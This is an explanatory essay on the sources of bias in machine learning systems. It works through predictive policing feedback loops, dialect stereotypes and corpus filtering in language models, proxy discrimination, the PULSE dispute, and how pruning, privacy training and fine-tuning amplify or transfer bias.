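Suppose a police force makes 100 patrols a day and divides them between districts A and B in proportion to its records for each. Each district starts with 10 records. Patrols discover a crime on 30% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B, so dividing them in proportion to the crime rates would send 60 to A. The table covers a few rounds and gives average results, rounded to whole numbers.

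| Day | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | New records in A | New records in B | A's share of all records |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 56% |
| 2 | 56 | 44 | 17 | 9 | 59% |
| 3 | 59 | 41 | 18 | 8 | 62% |
| 4 | 62 | 38 | 18 | 8 | 63% |

A's share passes the correct 60% on the third day, reaches about 89% after a year, and approaches 100% in the long run. Ensign and colleagues prove that any difference in crime rates leads to this result. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols.

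Even two districts with identical crime rates end up with unequal patrols, and the long-run split depends on the starting records and on luck. If past policing left 60 records in A and 40 in B, A gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records. The new records seem to confirm the old ones, but they show only where the police have been. If different racial groups live in the two districts, police will treat those groups differently even when the software has no information about race.

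Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. Suppose these reports match the true crime rates in the example above and get half the weight. A's share then settles at about 65% by Ensign and colleagues' formula, still above 60% but far from 100%.

The researchers also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, comparing the two districts with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379). Estimates of drug use suggested that the first should get 56.7% of the two districts' patrols. When the records included only discovered crime, the urn model eventually sent every patrol to the first district. A simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing product, gave widely different results from run to run and did not settle at the right figure.

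Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some of the discovered crimes out of the training data, with a larger share left out for districts that are patrolled more often. In the example above, if 80 of the 100 patrols go to A, they find 24 crimes there, and the other 20 patrols find 4 in B. Keeping 20% of A's discoveries and 80% of B's gives 4.8 and 3.2, which is the correct ratio of 3 to 2. The correction changes only the data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's model. In the Oakland simulations, it brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the right division, although PredPol's results stayed noisy.

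All of this assumes that officers on patrol discover crime at its true rate. If they look harder in one district, or ignore more crime there, the discarding rule would correct for the number of visits but not for that distortion. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their remedy may then fail. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, so it shows how a feedback loop can arise but doesn't measure what any police force did with the software.

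### Words that occur together

Developers pretrain a language model by training it to predict each word in a large collection of writing, called a corpus, from the words before it. They don't have to label the text by hand. The model gives every possible next word a probability p, and the loss is −log p for the word that came next.

Suppose a corpus contains the words "The nurse said that" 100 times, followed by "she" 90 times and "he" 10 times. A model that gives both words a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. Giving "she" 0.9 and "he" 0.1 reduces the average to 0.33, the lowest possible. The model learns to put "Paris" after "The capital of France is" in the same way. Predicting the next word correctly lowers the loss whether the text reflects a fact about geography or a stereotype about nurses.

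Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. Software computes them from a corpus so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks whether the words for one group are closer to a set of words for some trait than the words for another group are. Later researchers found that scores on such tests often fail to predict how a system behaves in use, so most recent studies examine what a model writes or decides.

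#### Dialect and covert stereotypes

A language model can respond to a person's group even when nobody has mentioned it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models short texts in African American English or standard American English. In one setting, the texts came in pairs with the same meaning. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They asked each model to predict what sort of person had said the text, and compared the answers for the two dialects. They adapted this method from an older experiment in which people listen to recordings and judge the speakers.

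Three of the model families, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, had "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" among the five adjectives they associated most strongly with African American English. Americans surveyed in 1933 and 1951 also had those three among their top five adjectives for African Americans. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, all the models gave much more favourable answers. The difference was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which their developer had trained further on human ratings of their answers. These two models' strongest associations were all positive for the words "African American" but all negative for the dialect.

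The dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models were less likely to match speakers of African American English with any job. The jobs they linked least with the dialect, such as professor, psychologist and economist, require a degree, while those they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

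These models are now several generations old. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) describes a smaller test of three newer models on 15 pairs of sentences. The models still guessed that speakers of African American English had less education and a working-class background, and Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 did this most. But when the researchers asked how likely the speaker was to get into trouble, the models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both dialects. With only 15 pairs, the test could easily miss a small difference.

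Hofmann and colleagues infer that the stereotypes come from the training data, because people hold them and people wrote the data. They did not trace the stereotypes to particular texts, and outsiders could not have done this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI does not publish those models' training corpora.

#### What open corpora contain

Some developers do publish their corpora. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 of them for African American English. It made up 0.007% of the documents in one widely used corpus, RedPajama, and no more than 0.18% in any of the others. The true shares may be lower, because the researchers found the documents with an automatic classifier, and human annotators saw features of the dialect in fewer than half of those they checked. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

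Much of the text that the corpora did contain, such as song lyrics and posts by corporate social media accounts, poorly represented how people talk. After three native speakers of the dialect judged samples from a corpus called C4, Deas and colleagues concluded that over a quarter of the texts may be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes. This figure is rough because the three speakers hardly agreed on which texts were stereotyped.

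Filtering made African American English scarcer in the training data. C4's creators dropped every page that contained a banned word, which removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those a classifier had identified as African American English. Most of the 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested were also more likely to keep standard English than African American English. A developer who cleans a corpus to make a model less offensive may therefore remove much of what a group wrote and leave what others wrote about it.

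#### From the corpus to the model

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the output of a language model, OLMo 7B, with its training corpus, Dolma. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, also published the corpus. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers took 100,000 documents that mentioned it and counted words such as "he" and "she" in the same sentences as the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%. For most occupations, the female share in the corpus was lower than women's share of the American workforce.

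The researchers then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million short texts about the same occupations, from openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". In the version with no further training after pretraining, the share of texts about women closely followed the share in the corpus but was somewhat more skewed. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) also found, on a much smaller scale, more men than women in the corpora and a lean towards men in the models trained on them.

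A match of this kind could have another cause, such as grammar or how common the words are. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tried to rule some of these out. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotyped word, for example "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair they measured how strongly the corpus linked the group with each word, using pointwise mutual information:

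PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are how often each word appears, and p(x, y) is how often they appear together. If one word occurs in 1% of passages and another in 10%, they would appear together in 0.1% of passages by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.4%, the PMI is log 4.

The more strongly the corpus favoured the stereotype in a pair, the more strongly the model tended to favour it, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training, was clear by step 2,000 in both models they checked, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and grew as the models became better at predicting text. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in stereotyped preferences came in the first 7% of pretraining. Yahia and colleagues conjecture that the model learns stereotypes through the same process by which it learns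 the language.

Correlations cannot prove this, but the study also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Changing the data changed the biases, though seldom in a way a developer could have planned. Leaving out text from Reddit, a discussion site, brought the models' gender preferences closer to even on two benchmarks, but moved their race scores on those benchmarks in opposite directions. Mixing two corpora sometimes produced a more stereotyped model than either corpus alone.

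Counting words in the data does not always explain what a model does. Thaler and colleagues found that versions of OLMo 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions wrote about women much more often than the original. They suggested that the fine-tuning data, in which 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female, might be the reason. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) looked into this by asking a newer model, OLMo 3, for stories about workers whose sex they did not state. The odds that it made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of fine-tuning as before, and 3.1 times as high after the last.

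The roughly 2.1 million examples used in the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the study's 15 occupations appeared in them mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the excess of female words is too small to explain the model's shift towards women. Something else in the training must have caused it, perhaps a feature of the examples that a count of gendered words does not capture.

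### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Ferrara explains that deleting the race or sex column from the data does not stop a model from discriminating, because other features act as proxies for the deleted one. Deleting the column is usually called "fairness through unawareness".

Suppose a lender trains a model on 1,000 past decisions, half of them about group A and half about group B. It approved 80% of A and 40% of B, and where the applicants lived made no difference to it. But 90% of A live in the north of the city and 90% of B live in the south. If the model can use the group, it scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.4. The lender now deletes the group and leaves the district. In the north, the past approval rate is

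0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

and in the south it is 44%. The model therefore scores northerners at 0.76 and southerners at 0.44. The average score is 0.73 for A and 0.47 for B, so deleting the group has closed only about a third of the gap. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it approves 90% of A and 10% of B. It also now turns away members of A who live in the south, although the old decisions never counted the south against anyone.

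The lender could delete the district too, but first names, schools, employers and shopping habits may also differ between the groups. Each may be a weak clue alone, but a model can combine hundreds of them. Removing them all would also make the predictions worse, as Mayson pointed out for tools that predict crime. In text, the clue may be the grammar. Hofmann and colleagues never gave the models anyone's race, but the models still discriminated based on dialect.

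In the hospital case, withholding race from the software did not prevent bias, because the bias came from choosing cost as the target. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs, so adding race would hardly have changed the predictions. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because the hospital had kept its patients' race in separate records. A company that deletes an attribute such as race from all its records can no longer check how its model treats each group.

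## Is the data the whole cause, or do the objective and the algorithm matter too?

A developer chooses which loss to minimise, what kind of formula to fit, and which of several fitted models to keep. In June 2020 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru argued on Twitter over whether bias comes only from the data or also from choices like these.

### The dispute over PULSE

The argument began with a Duke University program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) explains that many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred picture, so nobody can recover the original with certainty. The program starts from a random face produced by StyleGAN, a pretrained image generator, and adjusts it in 100 steps until the shrunken version matches the input. StyleGAN was trained on a collection of photographs called Flickr Face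 HQ.

On 20 June a Twitter user posted the program's output for a pixelated picture of Barack Obama. The output showed a white man. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the training photographs showed mainly white people, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, who then co-led AI ethics research at Google, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias". She recommended her tutorial, and according to VentureBeat she argued there that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

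LeCun then said that he had meant only this case. Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (The Gradient, 2020) reproduces LeCun's list of five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its objective and its deployment. LeCun still held that data were the primary source in most modern systems. Engineers used to design features by hand and could build their assumptions into them, but modern networks learn features from raw pixels, and LeCun saw no reason why the choice of network would favour one type of person. Maxim Raginsky called this a bold assertion that needed proof, since researchers otherwise describe learning as an interaction of data, architecture, training algorithm and loss. Charles Isbell objected that the focus on data takes responsibility away from the designer.

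Much of the rest of the argument was about tone. LeCun asked in his thread for a "non-emotional" discussion, which many readers found condescending to Gebru, an expert on the subject, and she withdrew. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reported that he left Twitter soon afterwards.

The philosophy paper *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) separates two questions that the participants often treated as one: where a bias is located, and who is morally or legally responsible for it. LeCun was mostly answering the first and Isbell the second. Even if a bias is entirely in the data, whoever chose the data may be responsible for it. The paper concludes that bias can enter through algorithm design and model building as well as through data.

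For PULSE itself, there is some evidence. Menon and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias:

- Their program searches only part of StyleGAN's range, and faces of people of colour might lie outside it. Searching other parts made no apparent difference.
- The search might miss faces that were there. Many more random starting points did not seem to help either.
- The program might fail more often on some groups. It found a matching face for 79% of Black people, 83% of white people and 90% of Latino people, which does not fit the pattern of turning everyone white.

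The remaining possible cause was StyleGAN. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black, and they conclude that any program built on it will inherit this bias. Their tests therefore mostly support LeCun's diagnosis, although the researchers did not retrain StyleGAN on other photographs. They also note that generators of this type can fail to reproduce parts of their training data, which could make a skew in the data worse.

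### When outputs are more skewed than the data

Bias amplification means that a model's outputs are more skewed than the data it learned from. A simple cause is that the model has to give one answer when the data support several.

Models trained on the same data can produce different skin tones, depending on their objective and algorithm. Suppose a blurred picture could equally well be any of 100 faces, of which 70 have a skin tone of 0.8 (light) and 30 have a tone of 0.3 (dark). A model that minimises squared error will always output the mean, 0.65, which matches none of the faces. One that minimises absolute error will always output the median, 0.8, so it will never show dark skin. A model that picks one of the 100 faces at random will show dark skin 30% of the time.

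El Mahdi El Mhamdi made a similar point against LeCun. He suggested that a system trained on the whole American population with squared error would make almost everyone look white, while one trained with absolute error might make more people look black. The effect runs the other way in this example, but he was right that the loss function matters.

The same problem occurs in classifiers. Suppose 70% of the people cooking in a set of photographs are women, and the photographs show the cooking clearly but not the person. A model that always guesses "woman" is right 70% of the time, while one that guesses "woman" for a random 70% of the pictures is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Rewarding accuracy therefore turns a 70% majority in the data into 100% of the predictions. A developer could avoid this by having the model report a probability of 0.7 instead of choosing a label.

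*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found bias amplification in both full-size and compressed models that label photographs of celebrities. But the researchers doubted some of their measurements. They found it hard to judge whether someone was wearing lipstick from the mouth alone, without clues such as the person's sex or other make-up. If the people who labelled the photographs relied on the same clues, the labels are doubtful, and so is any comparison of the models' predictions with them.

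A mismatch between the training data and the test can also look like amplification. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cooking pictures come from homes and 660 of those show women, while 200 come from restaurants and 40 of those show women. Women are 70% of the total but 82.5% of the home cooks. If an image generator is asked for people cooking at home and 82.5% of its pictures show women, it has matched the home pictures exactly, but a comparison with the whole dataset would suggest that it added 12.5 percentage points of bias. To measure amplification, a researcher has to compare the outputs with training examples of the same kind.

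### Changing the design and keeping the data

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, disputed the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset. She called this belief surprisingly common, despite clear evidence against it. She also argued on practical grounds that resampling or reweighting the data works only if the developer knows in advance which sensitive attributes cause the trouble and has complete labels for them and all their proxies. Few developers meet these conditions. If design choices also affect bias, changing them is an easier way to reduce it.

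The way to test this is to keep the data fixed and change something else.

#### Choosing among similar models

In the Azure experiment, Lewicki and colleagues gave Microsoft's automated model builder three public datasets that fairness researchers often use. Adult contains US census records for predicting income, while German Credit and COMPAS contain records of borrowers and criminal defendants, respectively. For each dataset, the platform built many models and ranked them by predictive performance. The researchers then compared the top-ranked model with the one that had the smallest demographic parity difference by age, race or sex.

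The top-ranked model was often more biased than nearly equal alternatives, by up to 12% for German Credit split by sex. It is unclear from the paper whether this figure is relative, but it is more likely to be in percentage points because the demographic parity difference is itself a gap between two percentages. A 12-point difference in bias would mean, for example, that one model approves 70% of men and 55% of women while another approves 70% of men and 67% of women.

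Some of this advantage may be luck, because a model picked for having the smallest gap among many will tend to look fairer than it would on new applicants. Still, the platform's ranking did not take fairness into account.

Objectives can cause harm even when predictions are accurate. Ferrara gives the example of an app that recommends routes to drivers. If it optimises only the overall flow of traffic, it may direct everyone away from certain neighbourhoods and ruin the shops there, even if its traffic data is accurate.

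#### Compressing a model

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it runs on a phone or costs less to operate. One method, pruning, removes parameters, usually those closest to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, a loss a developer might well accept.

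The new errors did not fall evenly. Hooker and colleagues report relative changes, from which one can work out the approximate new rates:

| | Full model | After pruning |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate, men | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| False positive rate, women | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Error rate, younger people | 5.17% | 6.24% |
| Error rate, older people | 5.73% | 7.78% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies bias, but for sex that depends on the measure. Pruning raised the false positive rate by half for men and by only 6% for women. Women still had the higher rate afterwards, and the gap between the sexes narrowed slightly, from 3.2 to 3.0 percentage points. The result for age supports the conclusion more clearly, since older people started with more errors and the gap grew from about 0.6 to 1.5 points.

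#### Training for privacy

Developers can also choose to protect the privacy of the people in the training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single example has much influence on the finished model, so an outsider can learn little about who was in the dataset. Developers usually achieve it by changing how the model learns from each example's gradient, which is a list of the parameter changes that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. The software shortens any gradient above a set length, which researchers call clipping, and then adds random noise.

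Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cut the number of training images of the handwritten digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. An ordinary model trained on this data recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. A model trained on the same data with differential privacy recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

The two changes to training, clipping the gradients and adding noise, both lowered accuracy on 8s, the rare digit. At first, the average gradient for 8s had a length of about 12, while those for the common digits were below 3, because the model had more left to learn about 8s. With a clipping limit of 1, a gradient of length 12 loses eleven-twelfths of its influence and one of length 3 loses two-thirds. A typical batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, too few for the noise to average out. Clipping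 alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%, and adding noise reduced it further to 77%.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar effect with faces. They trained a model to predict people's sex from 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. Scarcity was not the only factor. In a collection of nature photographs, reptiles were fairly rare, but the private model still classified them accurately. The researchers had also picked the digit 8 partly because it was already hard for models to classify. Developers cannot correct the problem by giving the rare group more weight, since that would invalidate the privacy guarantee.

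### How biased decisions can favour the group they harmed

As the earlier example of police searches showed, prejudice against a group can produce a model that favours it. Rambachan and Roth extend the argument to hiring, where it needs three assumptions:

- The outcome is known only for people whom a decision-maker selected, such as applicants whom a manager hired.
- The manager holds one group to a higher standard than the other.
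- The manager also knows something useful that the records leave out, such as how an applicant came across at interview.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants who look the same on paper. In each group, 40 interview very well, and 90% of them would do the job well. Another 40 interview fairly well, and 60% of them would do the job well. The remaining 20 interview badly, and 30% of them would do the job well. The true rate of good performers is therefore 66% in each group.

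The manager hires anyone from A with at least an even chance of doing well, which means the first 80. From B the manager demands a 70% chance, and so hires only the 40 who interviewed best. Of those hired, 60 of the 80 from A do well, and 36 of the 40 from B. A developer who has only the applicants' groups and these records could train three different models:

| What the model predicts | Training examples | Score for A | Score for B |
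|---|---|---:|---:|
| Doing the job well | Hired applicants | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Being hired | All applicants | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Being hired and doing well | All applicants | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The first model favours B because of the manager's prejudice against B, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. If the manager had used the lower bar for both groups, both would score 0.75. The other two models inherit the prejudice. A developer might build the third without noticing, by filling in missing outcomes as zeros, a practice Rambachan and Roth say is common in some medical applications.

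None of the three scores matches the true rate of 66% for both groups. Bias reversal makes a model more favourable to a group, but it doesn't make the model accurate. Reversal can also turn favouritism into a disadvantage. If the manager had lowered the hiring standard for B to help it, a model trained on the job performance of those hired would rate B below A.

The reversal disappears if the manager learns nothing from the interview, because the people hired from B are then no better than the rest of B. It can also disappear if supervisors rate good workers from B unfairly, which is the label bias described earlier. The proof also assumes unlimited data, and a manager who hires only one or two people from B leaves too few examples for a reliable estimate. If the developer withholds group membership from the model, the effect depends on the remaining proxies, and in some cases the gap between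 the groups moves the opposite way.

Rambachan and Roth also tested their theory on records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They created artificial datasets by pretending that some of these searches had not happened, using a stricter or looser standard for each race. As they made the simulated officers more biased against African Americans, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband rated fewer African Americans as high risk, while models that predicted the searches themselves rated more of them as high risk. The simulation shows that the mechanism works on realistic records, but not how biased the actual officers were or whether police software has ever reversed a bias in practice.

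### Pretraining and the developer's later training

Researchers can also separate the causes by studying language models, because developers train them in stages. Developers pretrain a model on a large corpus, fine-tune it to follow instructions, and often train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers can change the pretraining data and compare the resulting models, or track how one pretrained model changes through the later stages.

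Yahia and colleagues found that changing the pretraining data changed the biases, and Gadhia and colleagues found that later training roughly tripled OLMo 3's odds of writing a worker in a story as a woman. If a pretrained model made 30% of such workers women, tripling its odds would raise that to about 56%, with no change to the pretraining corpus.

A simplified version of training on ratings shows how this can happen. The developer rewards the model for answers that people rate highly, but penalises it for moving too far from the pretrained model. With the usual penalty, the ideal result is

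new odds = old odds × exp[(r₁ − r₂) ÷ β]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the ratings for a story about a woman and the same story about a man, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the story about the woman is rated 0.2 higher, perhaps because raters slightly prefer less stereotyped stories. If β is 0.2, the share of women rises from 30% to about 54%. If β is 0.05, it rises to about 96%. The corpus and the ratings are the same in both cases, and only β, which the developer chooses, differs. But if the pretrained model never writes about women, its old odds are zero, and no value of β will change that.

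Later training may also fail to reduce a bias if the ratings do not cover it. This could explain why Hofmann and colleagues found dialect stereotypes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 even though the models gave favourable answers about African Americans. Raters may have noticed openly racist answers but had little chance to see the effect of dialect.

Fine-tuning can also make bias worse. *Bias in the Machine?* cites research by Degelin and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning intensified biases linked to signs of people's social identity.

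Choices made after training can also affect bias. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely, and *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) cites several studies in which this amplified existing biases in language models. Standard quantization is designed only to keep the compressed model's calculations close to the original's, and Fair-GPTQ adds a penalty for treating groups differently. In the paper's illustration, a version of Llama 3.1 compressed in the standard way gives stereotyped answers to questions about race and social class, while the version compressed with Fair-GPTQ answers "Unknown". These are selected examples, so they show that the compression objective can matter but not how often it does.

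### What "determines" can mean

LeCun's claim about Senegal and Hooker's claim about design can both be true. LeCun's describes what happens when the data change and the algorithm stays the same, and Hooker's describes the reverse. Often, a bias can't be divided into a percentage caused by each. In the digit experiment, the ordinary model was about two percentage points less accurate on 8s, which had few examples, than on 2s. Adding privacy lowered accuracy on the plentiful 2s by one point. With both few examples and privacy, accuracy on 8s was 22 points below the ordinary model's accuracy on 2s. About 19 of those points come from the combination, so assigning them to either the data or the algorithm would be arbitrary.

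Several models can also be equally accurate on the same data. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and 50 in each group would repay. One model wrongly approves 10 people in A and wrongly rejects 10 in B. Another makes five mistakes of each kind in each group. Both are 90% accurate, but the first approves 60 people from A and 40 from B, while the second approves 50 from each. A loss that only counts mistakes is the same for both models. The developer may choose between them deliberately, or may leave the choice to the software's default settings or to chance.

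In other cases no choice of model will remove the errors. In the earlier example of the employer's test, the model's only input was the score, so changing the threshold could only move errors from one group to the other.

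## Does a pretrained model's bias survive when a customer adapts it?

Many customers adapt a pretrained model before they use it, by fine-tuning it on their own examples, training a small model on top of it, or writing instructions for it. When the pretrained model's bias persists after adaptation, this is called bias transfer. Researchers have found it with all three methods, though fine-tuning on enough well-chosen examples often removes much of the bias. How much remains depends largely on which parameters the customer's training can change and on what the customer's examples contain.

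### Why training can leave a bias untouched

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For two inputs, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, or w·x for short. If the loss is the squared difference between the score and the label y, one training step on an example x changes the weights to

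new w = w − η (w·x − y) x

Here η sets the size of the step. The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error, so each step only adds or subtracts a multiple of the example. If an input is 0 in every example, its weight never changes.

Suppose a model tells dogs (label 1) from cats (label −1). The first input measures how doglike the animal looks, 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, and the second counts the people in the picture. In the pretraining data, people mostly appeared with dogs, so the model starts with weights (1, 1). A customer fine-tunes it on pictures without people, so the second input is always 0. With η = 1, a dog (0.5, 0) gets a score of 0.5, which is 0.5 too low, and the weights become (1.25, 1). A cat (−0.5, 0) then moves them to about (1.44, 1). Training ends at weights (2, 1), which give all the customer's pictures the correct score.

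The second weight is still 1. A cat with one person gets −1 + 1 = 0, halfway between cat and dog, and a cat with two people gets 1, the score a dog should get. If the customer had started with weights of (0, 0), training would have ended at (2, 0), and people would not have affected the score.

The same applies to any direction at right angles to all of the examples, and such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than inputs. With 500 examples and 2,000 inputs, there are at least 1,500 independent directions in which the weights cannot change. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, would slowly reduce the second weight. The customer could also add equal numbers of pictures of people with each animal, which would bring the second weight to 0, though this remedy may fail in a neural network.

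### What happened in image models

A neural network works in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new numbers, and the last layer produces the answer. A customer can retrain all the layers, or freeze the earlier ones and train only a new last layer, which takes less computation.

Salman and colleagues compared the two methods by planting a bias in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures, pretrained a network on the collection, and adapted it to other image collections that had no yellow squares. They then added the square to test pictures that the adapted network had classified correctly and counted how often its answer became wrong. The square caused more errors in these networks than in networks pretrained on clean pictures, whichever layers the researchers had retrained. The effect was smaller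 when they had retrained all the layers, and in several other network designs the square then had little effect. Adding the square to more of the dog pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but did not consistently make the adapted networks more sensitive.

The researchers next tried to remove the bias by adding the square to the new training pictures at random, so that it gave no clue to the answer. This worked when they retrained all the layers, but some of the bias remained when they trained only the last layer.

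The dog and cat example suggests why. If the frozen layers pass on only the sum of the two inputs, a dog alone gives 0.5 + 0 and a cat with one person gives −0.5 + 1, so the last layer receives 0.5 in both cases. Training only that layer can't separate the two cases, however balanced the customer's data is. Retraining the earlier layers could separate the animal from the people again. Real networks pass on hundreds of numbers or more, so the mixing is rarely this complete.

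Salman and colleagues also tested biases that could arise without anyone planting a marker. In one experiment, they pretrained a network on pictures in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. Much like the customer above, they then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal with no people in them. The presence of people still pushed the network towards "dog", even after they retrained all the layers.

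Another experiment trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The pretraining data had 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, but 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. The network learned to lean towards "old" for men and "young" for women. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 10,000 new pictures. They tried one set with only women and others with both sexes, and each sex in a set was half old and half young. In every case, the network relied more on sex than one pretrained on balanced data did.

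This held even when they retrained all the layers on equal numbers of men and women, so full retraining on balanced data does not always work as well as it did for the yellow square. This may be because a yellow square has nothing to do with recognising animals, while hair and skin give clues to both age and sex.

The last experiments tested for biases that ImageNet already had. A network trained on it tends to label a picture "chain-link fence" when it has a chain-like pattern and "tennis ball" when it has a round yellow shape. The researchers adapted the network to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with no category for fences or balls. When they laid the chain pattern over the test pictures, the network's predictions shifted heavily towards particular categories, and hats had a similar effect. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 did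 not react this way to the chain pattern.

These are not biases against groups of people, but they could become so. For example, if a customer's model for photographs of people remained sensitive to hats, it could make more mistakes about groups who usually cover their heads.

### How much data it takes to overwrite a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, so that it would be very sensitive to sex, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 CelebA pictures to recognise another attribute, such as glasses or earrings. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

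For 7 of 11 attributes, the network that had learned to recognise sex ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three networks. It was more biased than all three for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Bias was more likely to transfer when the attribute was strongly linked to sex in the fine-tuning data, because recognising sex then helped to predict the attribute. It was also more likely to transfer when the attribute was harder to see than the person's sex.

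The choice of starting network mattered less with more data, and stopped mattering at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. Networks with no pretraining were fairer when data were scarce, but much less accurate.

A customer with few pictures can change the mix instead. In a further test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a network pretrained with MoCo, a common method, wrongly labeled men as having eye bags far more often than women. Wang and Russakovsky raised that share in the fine-tuning data, either by using different pictures or by giving the existing pictures of women more weight, and left the test data unchanged. The table measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random person with eye bags than to a random person without them.

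| Women's share of people with eye bags | Accuracy, new pictures | False positive gap, new pictures | Accuracy, reweighting | False positive gap, reweighting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Raising the share from 20% to 30% with new pictures cut the gap by about two-fifths, with almost no loss of accuracy. The fairest mix differed from the population on which the customer would use the model.

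Under-representation in the pretraining data also carried over to the adapted model, and was again fairly easy to offset. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained networks on only one of two types of face, such as people with blond hair but not brown, then fine-tuned them to recognise both. When the missing type made up 10% of the positive examples in fine-tuning, the networks did worse on it than networks whose pretraining data included it. Raising its share to 30% closed the gap for 8 of 12 pairs of types with 1,024 fine-tuning pictures, and for 6 with 128.

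### Why the image studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky always retrained the whole network, and they think frozen layers probably explain why Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion. This fits the yellow square experiment, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the biases in the other experiments also survived full retraining.

The studies also used different standards for deciding whether bias had transferred. Salman and colleagues looked for any extra sensitivity compared with a network that had a clean start. Wang and Russakovsky counted a bias as transferred only if it exceeded that of the most biased of three ordinary networks, and they were willing to skew the fine-tuning data to counteract it.

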